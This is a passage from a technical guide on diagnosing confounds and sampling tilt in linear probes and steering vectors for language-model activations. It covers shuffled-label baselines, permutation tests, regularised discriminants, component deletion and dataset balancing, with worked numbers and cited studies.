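The ordinary covariance matrix would count the gap between the classes as background variance. When the two flat clouds are 30 units apart, the vertical variance is 226 overall but only 1 within the classes. A correct truth probe then has a 100% share on the first ordinary component and 0% on the first within-class component, so only the within-class test avoids wrongly flagging the probe as collapsed.

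Every share matters, not just the first, because small confounds can add up. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, part of the probe lies outside all the components with nonzero variance, and that part needs its own entry in the list.

### Step 2: a baseline from shuffled labels

Shuffled labels leave only sampling error, so the expected share on component j, with eigenvalue eⱼ, is about

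eⱼ / (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_d).

In the earlier 100-dimensional example, with 100 examples and an unrelated nuisance along v, this gives 101/200, or about 50%. The same calculation for the true labels gave 34%, so the probe leans towards v less than a meaningless one would. A random vector, whose average share is 1%, is the wrong baseline because comparing the probe with it would suggest that the labels had pulled the probe towards v.

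The formula divides one expected value by another, which is not quite the same as averaging the share. Over many shuffles, the share on v averages about 35% and exceeds about 80% in one shuffle out of twenty. For the true labels, it averages about 24%. Running the shuffles is therefore safer than relying on the formula.

Because shuffled shares vary so much, even the 80% share that came from a confound with a correlation of 0.2 would barely stand out. The standardised covariance is more sensitive:

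zⱼ = √n × cov(uⱼ·x, y) / (sd(uⱼ·x) × sd(y)).

With shuffled labels, zⱼ lies between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time, whatever the component's variance. A correlation of 0.2 gives a z of about 2 with 100 examples and 20 with 10,000. Emneby and colleagues computed z for birth years in Llama-2-7B, using half of the prompts to find the components and the other half to measure the covariances. Of 4,096 components, 120 had covariances more than three standard errors from zero, compared with about 11 expected by chance. Roughly 110 components were therefore related to birth year or to something correlated with it.

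The pseudocode shuffles the labels of R, which has no gap between the classes. If it shuffled the labels of the original activations instead, the gap would count as noise. With the clouds 30 units apart, the vertical direction would then have an expected share of 226/326, or 69%, instead of 1%.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) show in *SteerCheck* how much the choice of baseline matters for steering. They built a mean-difference vector from 128 pairs of texts to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. They compared it with 320 random vectors and with 320 vectors made from the same pairs after reversing the sign of randomly chosen differences. They scaled all the vectors so that each changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

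| Baseline | Spread of its cosine with the real vector (standard deviation) | 95th percentile of steering effect | Vectors that beat the real one (effect 4.23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Sign-reversed pairs | 0.577 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The real vector passed the significance threshold they had set in advance against the random vectors but not against the sign-reversed ones. Luo and colleagues also derive an approximation for the spread of the cosine. Let dᵢ be the difference within pair i and u the unit vector along the mean difference. Then:

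1. The component of a sign-reversed vector along u has a standard deviation of rms(dᵢ·u)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over pairs.
2. The vector's length is about rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n.
3. The ratio is A = rms(dᵢ·u)/rms(‖dᵢ‖), which does not contain n.

Adding pairs therefore does not make the sign-reversed vectors more random. The square of A is an expected share like the one above, and when one direction dominates, it is too high for the same reason. In one group of seven layers, A ranged from 0.78 to 0.97 and the simulated spread from 0.64 to 0.87.

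All four vectors that beat the real one had cosine similarities above 0.80 with it. They may have worked because they still contained the intended concept, so losing to them is weak evidence against the real vector. Subtracting the mean difference from every pair before reversing signs would make the baseline cleaner, for the same reason that the pseudocode shuffles R.

### What a permutation test adds

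A permutation test turns the shuffles into a p-value. Zhao uses the formula

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels) / (N + 1).

With N = 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. Zhao obtained this p-value for all five models when testing how well their activations predicted the scores from despair to compassion. Zhao also deleted the probe's direction in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which cut R² from 0.78 to 0.27. Deleting a direction fitted to shuffled scores left R² at 0.78.

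These controls make sampling error an unlikely explanation but, like the shuffled birth years, can't rule out a confound. Zhao's third control is more informative about confounds: a model that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs reached an R² of 0.44, so vocabulary alone predicts a good part of the score.

For PLS with several labels, the standard permutation test can make the first component look significant when it isn't, because after each shuffle it rotates the shuffled components to match the original ones as closely as possible. In *Evaluating permutation-based inference for partial least squares analysis of neuroimaging data*, Danyluik, Zeighami and colleagues (2025) applied the test to pure noise with 90 variables on one side and 10 on the other. With rotation, the first component came out significant in nearly every dataset, although rotating only the smaller side caused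 fewer errors in small samples. The first component of any dataset already has the largest possible covariance, so rotation can only move covariance from it to later components. The original first component is therefore compared with shuffled values that are too low.

A probe with a single label avoids this fault because it has only one component, so the rotation can only flip its sign. But in a large dataset, even a single-label probe can pass the unrotated test because of a weak effect. The test rarely passed noise, yet in 28,804 people from UK Biobank all 17 possible components were significant, including weak and unstable ones. With 10,000 examples, a correlation of only 0.03 between a nuisance and the label is three standard errors from zero. A significant result in a large dataset is therefore very little evidence that a probe measures the right thing.

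Danyluik and colleagues recommend checking the size of the covariance and its split-half stability as well. To measure stability, they randomly split the data in half 100 times and correlated the weights from the two halves. Stability stayed low for pure noise, but their noise had equal variance in every direction, so it had no dominant component for the weights to align with. Helmer and colleagues simulated data with unequal variances and found that PLS weights could be stable but wrong.

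The same can happen to a probe. In a layer where one component holds 99% of the variance, two probes fitted to independent sets of coin-flip labels would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.85. Danyluik and colleagues ignore the sign of the cosine because the sign of a PLS component is arbitrary. The labels determine a probe's sign, so it is better to keep the sign when comparing probes. Positive and negative cosines from coin-flip labels then cancel on average.

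### Step 3: more examples

For a balanced label of ±1, the expected squared length of the covariance vector along component j is cⱼ² + eⱼ/n, where cⱼ is the true covariance. Only the second term shrinks as n grows. In the running example, the share on v changes as follows.

| Examples | Nuisance unrelated to the label | Nuisance with a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 79% |
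| 10,000 | 1% | 80% |

If the share keeps falling as examples are added, it comes from a sampling tilt, but if it levels off above zero, it comes from a confound or from the property itself. The added examples have to be independent, since rewording the same 100 questions ten times adds little new information about topic.

If no more examples are available, splitting the data into two halves can help. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the product of the halves' covariances on component j has an expected value of cⱼ², without the noise term. A single product is very noisy, and averaging over many random splits only partly reduces the noise.

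### Step 4: a probe that accounts for variance

If the regularised discriminant (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δ is at a large angle to the difference in means Δ and classifies held-out examples much more accurately than Δ does, then Δ has substantial weight on directions with high within-class variance.

Sadeghi and Becker compared the discriminant with the mean difference for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. With λ near τ, the average within-class variance, the discriminant scored a random positive example above a random negative one 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the mean difference. But the mean difference was better for steering truthfulness. When both had the same side effect on neutral text, the discriminant at λ = τ had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. Low accuracy is therefore a reason to investigate a mean difference, but not to discard it for steering.

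The amount of regularisation the comparison needs depends on the number of examples per dimension. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) separated factual from hallucinated answers in three models with about 4,000 dimensions, using 4,135 to 20,000 examples, or roughly one to five per dimension. On the same measure, the mean difference scored 0.834, a discriminant with regularised covariance 0.920 and regularised logistic regression 0.952. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues, 2026) had 280 to 600 examples per dimension, and regularising the covariance made almost no difference.

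An unregularised comparison probe can also fail, as the LDA directions did when they performed worse than random ones on harmful prompts. For birth years in Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues found that an unregularised regression's squared error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on new ones, while a regularised probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. In a small transformer, the unregularised probe was more accurate even on held-out data, but steering with it had almost no effect.

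The variance of the activations was 3.83 along their regularised birth-year probe and 25,570 along the first principal component. At most 0.015% of the probe's squared length can therefore lie on that component, which is less than the average for a random vector. A covariance probe on the same activations could still lean towards the first component. At their setting, the regression divided the covariance on each component by that component's variance plus 1.25, which almost removed the first component. A covariance probe skips that division. Even with 8,000 prompts, its typical sampling error along the first component would be √25,570/√8,000, or about 1.8. This is close to the largest possible covariance along the regularised probe, which is √3.83, or about 2.0, because the labels have unit variance. Sampling error could therefore have seriously tilted a covariance probe towards the first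 component, even though it did not tilt the regularised one.

### Step 5: deleting the leading components

For a difference in means, deleting components from the activations and refitting gives the same result as deleting them from Δ. In the running example with a correlation of 0.2, deleting v raises accuracy from 60% to 84%, because v added far more noise than information. If deleting components lowers accuracy, they contained information about the label, which could come from the property or from a confound.

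Bhandari and colleagues did the reverse and kept only the leading directions of Gemma 2 2B's activations, then retrained a small neural network to detect correct answers. They trained it on trivia questions from TriviaQA and tested it on that dataset and two others. The table shows how much of its above-chance performance remained.

| Directions kept, of 2,304 | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
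| 256 | 94% | 97% | 102% |
| 64 | 85% | 95% | 56% |
| 16 | 72% | 75% | not significant |

The top 16 directions held most of the usable information on TriviaQA but almost none of it on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. A test on one dataset can therefore overstate how much the top directions matter.

Deleting Δ itself is not a useful test. When Lee and colleagues did this, detection fell to 0.499, which they take as evidence that the mean shift is necessary. But deleting Δ always makes the class means equal, so detection would fall for any label, confounded or not.

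### Step 6: components found without labels

This step checks for model-forced alignment, which can affect a fitted probabilistic PLS model but not a probe computed directly from the covariance. It shows up as fitted weights that match the principal components while the plain covariance with the label points in a different direction, as in the running example.

When a covariance probe agrees with an unlabelled component, the reason is ambiguous. To narrow it down, one can take text in which the labelled property hardly varies and divide the variance along the probe by the average variance per dimension. A high ratio means that the activations vary along the probe for reasons other than the labelled property. If the ratio is close to 1 on this text but high on the labelled dataset, the extra variation comes from something in the labelled dataset, either the property or a confound that the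 neutral text lacks.

### Why one labelled dataset is not enough

No statistic computed from the activations and labels of a single dataset can separate a confound from genuine alignment. The running example gives a short proof. Suppose the nuisance g has a mean of 2y and a variance of 96 within each class, which is the case with a correlation of 0.2:

x = yw + gv + e.

Write g as 2y + g′, where g′ is independent of the label. Then

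x = y(w + 2v) + g′v + e.

The second equation also describes a different situation, in which the property shifts the activations by w + 2v and the nuisance is independent of the label. The correct direction is w in the first situation and w + 2v in this one. Both situations produce the same activations and labels with the same probabilities, so shares, p-values, learning curves and held-out accuracy have the same distribution in both.

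Telling them apart requires a measurement of the nuisance, or data in which its relation to the label is different.

### Step 7: balancing or reversing the nuisance

In the first situation, the probe's accuracy falls from 60% to 52% on data where the nuisance is balanced, and to 44% where its correlation is reversed. In the second, accuracy stays at 60% in both tests. Reversing the correlation usually gives a clearer result than balancing the nuisance. For example, the early-layer truth probes of Poulis and colleagues looked almost perfect until they were tested on negated statements.

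If the existing dataset contains every combination of label and nuisance, one can balance it by weighting. With m_yg for the mean activation of examples with label y and nuisance value g, the balanced difference is

Δ_bal = ½[(m₁₁ − m₀₁) + (m₁₀ − m₀₀)].

Δ_bal compares positive and negative examples at the same value of the nuisance, so Δ − Δ_bal estimates the confound's contribution to Δ.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) weights four such groups equally to separate whether an answer is correct from whether it is judged correct by the model that gave it. It also compares a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. With s₊ and s₋ for the model's judgements of the two answers (+1 or −1), the difference between their activations is

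d = 2b_correct + (s₊ − s₋)b_judged + (s₊ + s₋)b_both + noise.

The effect of the question cancels. Least squares can recover the three vectors if the data include at least three of the four possible pairs of judgements. If the model always judged its answers accurately, only the sum of the first two vectors would be recoverable, however large the dataset.

Bhandari and colleagues balance their labels by appending "True" or "False" to a model's answer and labelling the text by whether that word correctly describes the answer. Correct and incorrect answers are equally common under both labels, so neither the appended word nor the answer's length or style can predict the label.

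Neural-network probes trained this way on TriviaQA beat probes trained with ordinary correct-or-incorrect labels in five of six tests on other datasets. The ordinary probes did better on TriviaQA itself in two of the three models, which is what a confound specific to TriviaQA would produce. However, the two kinds of probe also use activations from different tokens, so the difference may not be due entirely to the labels.

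A balanced test covers only the nuisance factors that someone thought to balance. For example, a probe that passes a test balanced for topic may still depend on length.

### Reading the results together

| Shuffled labels (step 2) | More examples (step 3) | Unlabelled components (step 6) | Nuisance balanced or reversed (step 7) | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance on the component is within the shuffled range | Share keeps falling | Probe leans towards top components | No consistent change | Sampling tilt |
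| Outside the range once n is large | Share levels off above zero | Agreement possible | Accuracy falls, and may drop below chance | Confound tilt |
| Outside the range once n is large | Share levels off above zero | Agreement possible | Accuracy and direction hold | Genuine alignment |
| Plain covariance may be within the range | Fitted weights stay on the component | Fitted weights match, plain covariance does not | Fitted weights stay on the component | Model-forced alignment |

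The table leaves out steps 1, 4 and 5 because they measure how large a tilt is and how much it matters, and every explanation except the last can give the same results on them. The explanations can also occur together. For example, with a small dataset and a weak confound, the share will fall at first and then level off.

### Remedies and their costs

Standardising the coordinates takes little compute and deals with single outlier coordinates, but it leaves high-variance directions that are spread over many correlated coordinates. Lee and colleagues standardised the activations for all their methods, and the mean difference still scored 0.118 below logistic regression.

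Whitening, which equalises the variance in every direction, changes how a probe reads activations but not how it steers:

1. The whitened activation is x̃ = Σ_W^(−½)x, so the whitened mean difference is Δ̃ = Σ_W^(−½)Δ.
2. The score is Δ̃·x̃ = ΔᵀΣ_W⁻¹x, which is the LDA score.
3. Converting Δ̃ back into a displacement of the original activations gives Σ_W^(½)Δ̃ = Δ, with any tilt still in it.

Full whitening also magnifies noise when examples are scarce. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the score of logistic regression from 0.952 to 0.790. *Improving clinical interpretability of linear neuroimaging models through feature whitening* (2026) whitens only chosen pairs of brain measurements, and for matching regions of the left and right hemispheres it uses a strength of 0.3, where 1 is full whitening. This keeps some of the correlations that may differ between patients and healthy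 people. The paper computes the whitening matrix from the training data alone, and the same precaution applies to probes. Activations have no such natural pairs, so the regularised discriminant is the closest equivalent.

Another remedy is to remove the top principal components of activations on neutral text. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged the activations and subtracted the mean across emotions. Although the topics were the same for every emotion, they found that confounds sometimes influenced the vectors. They therefore removed enough of the top components from emotionally neutral transcripts to account for half of the variance in those transcripts.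 This reduced some of the fluctuation from token to token. Their main findings also held without this step, and they think some confounds from the dataset probably remain.

Neutral text is a better source of components to delete than the labelled data, where a top component may be the concept itself. In two of the city datasets of Poulis and colleagues, deleting the first component would have removed more than half of the truth probe. Neutral text doesn't remove this risk entirely, because a concept can share a direction with ordinary variation. If the concept's direction is at 60 degrees to a deleted component, it loses a quarter of its squared length. The number of components deleted at a threshold of half the variance also varies widely between models. In the middle layers that Li and Subramani measured, it would be one in Pythia-6.9B and 310 in OLMo 2 7B.

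Balancing the data removes the confound from the examples themselves, and unlike whitening, it also corrects the steering vector. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), results on Waterbirds, a set of bird images with misleading backgrounds, improve steadily as the direction is shifted from a trained probe to the difference in means. The paper's argument for the difference in means assumes that the unwanted concept varies independently in the examples used to estimate the direction, as it does in a balanced set.

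The main drawback of balancing is that it needs more data. Suppose 1,000 examples are split evenly between the classes, and 90% of the positive examples have the nuisance while 90% of the negative ones lack it. The two rare combinations have 50 examples each, so an exactly balanced subset keeps only 200. Weighting the four groups equally uses every example, but the result is only as precise as one from 360 balanced examples. If the nuisance and the label always occur together, two of the groups are empty and the researcher has to collect or write new examples.

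Balanced labels can also leave a covariance probe with less signal to use. With Bhandari and colleagues' labels, the separate effects of the answer's correctness and the appended word cancel in the difference in means, leaving only activity that reflects whether the two agree. The difference in means scored 0.54 to 0.66 on validation questions from TriviaQA, while the neural networks scored 0.76 to 0.81. Part of this gap may come from the design of the labels, because a neural network can compute the agreement from two separate signals and a linear probe cannot.
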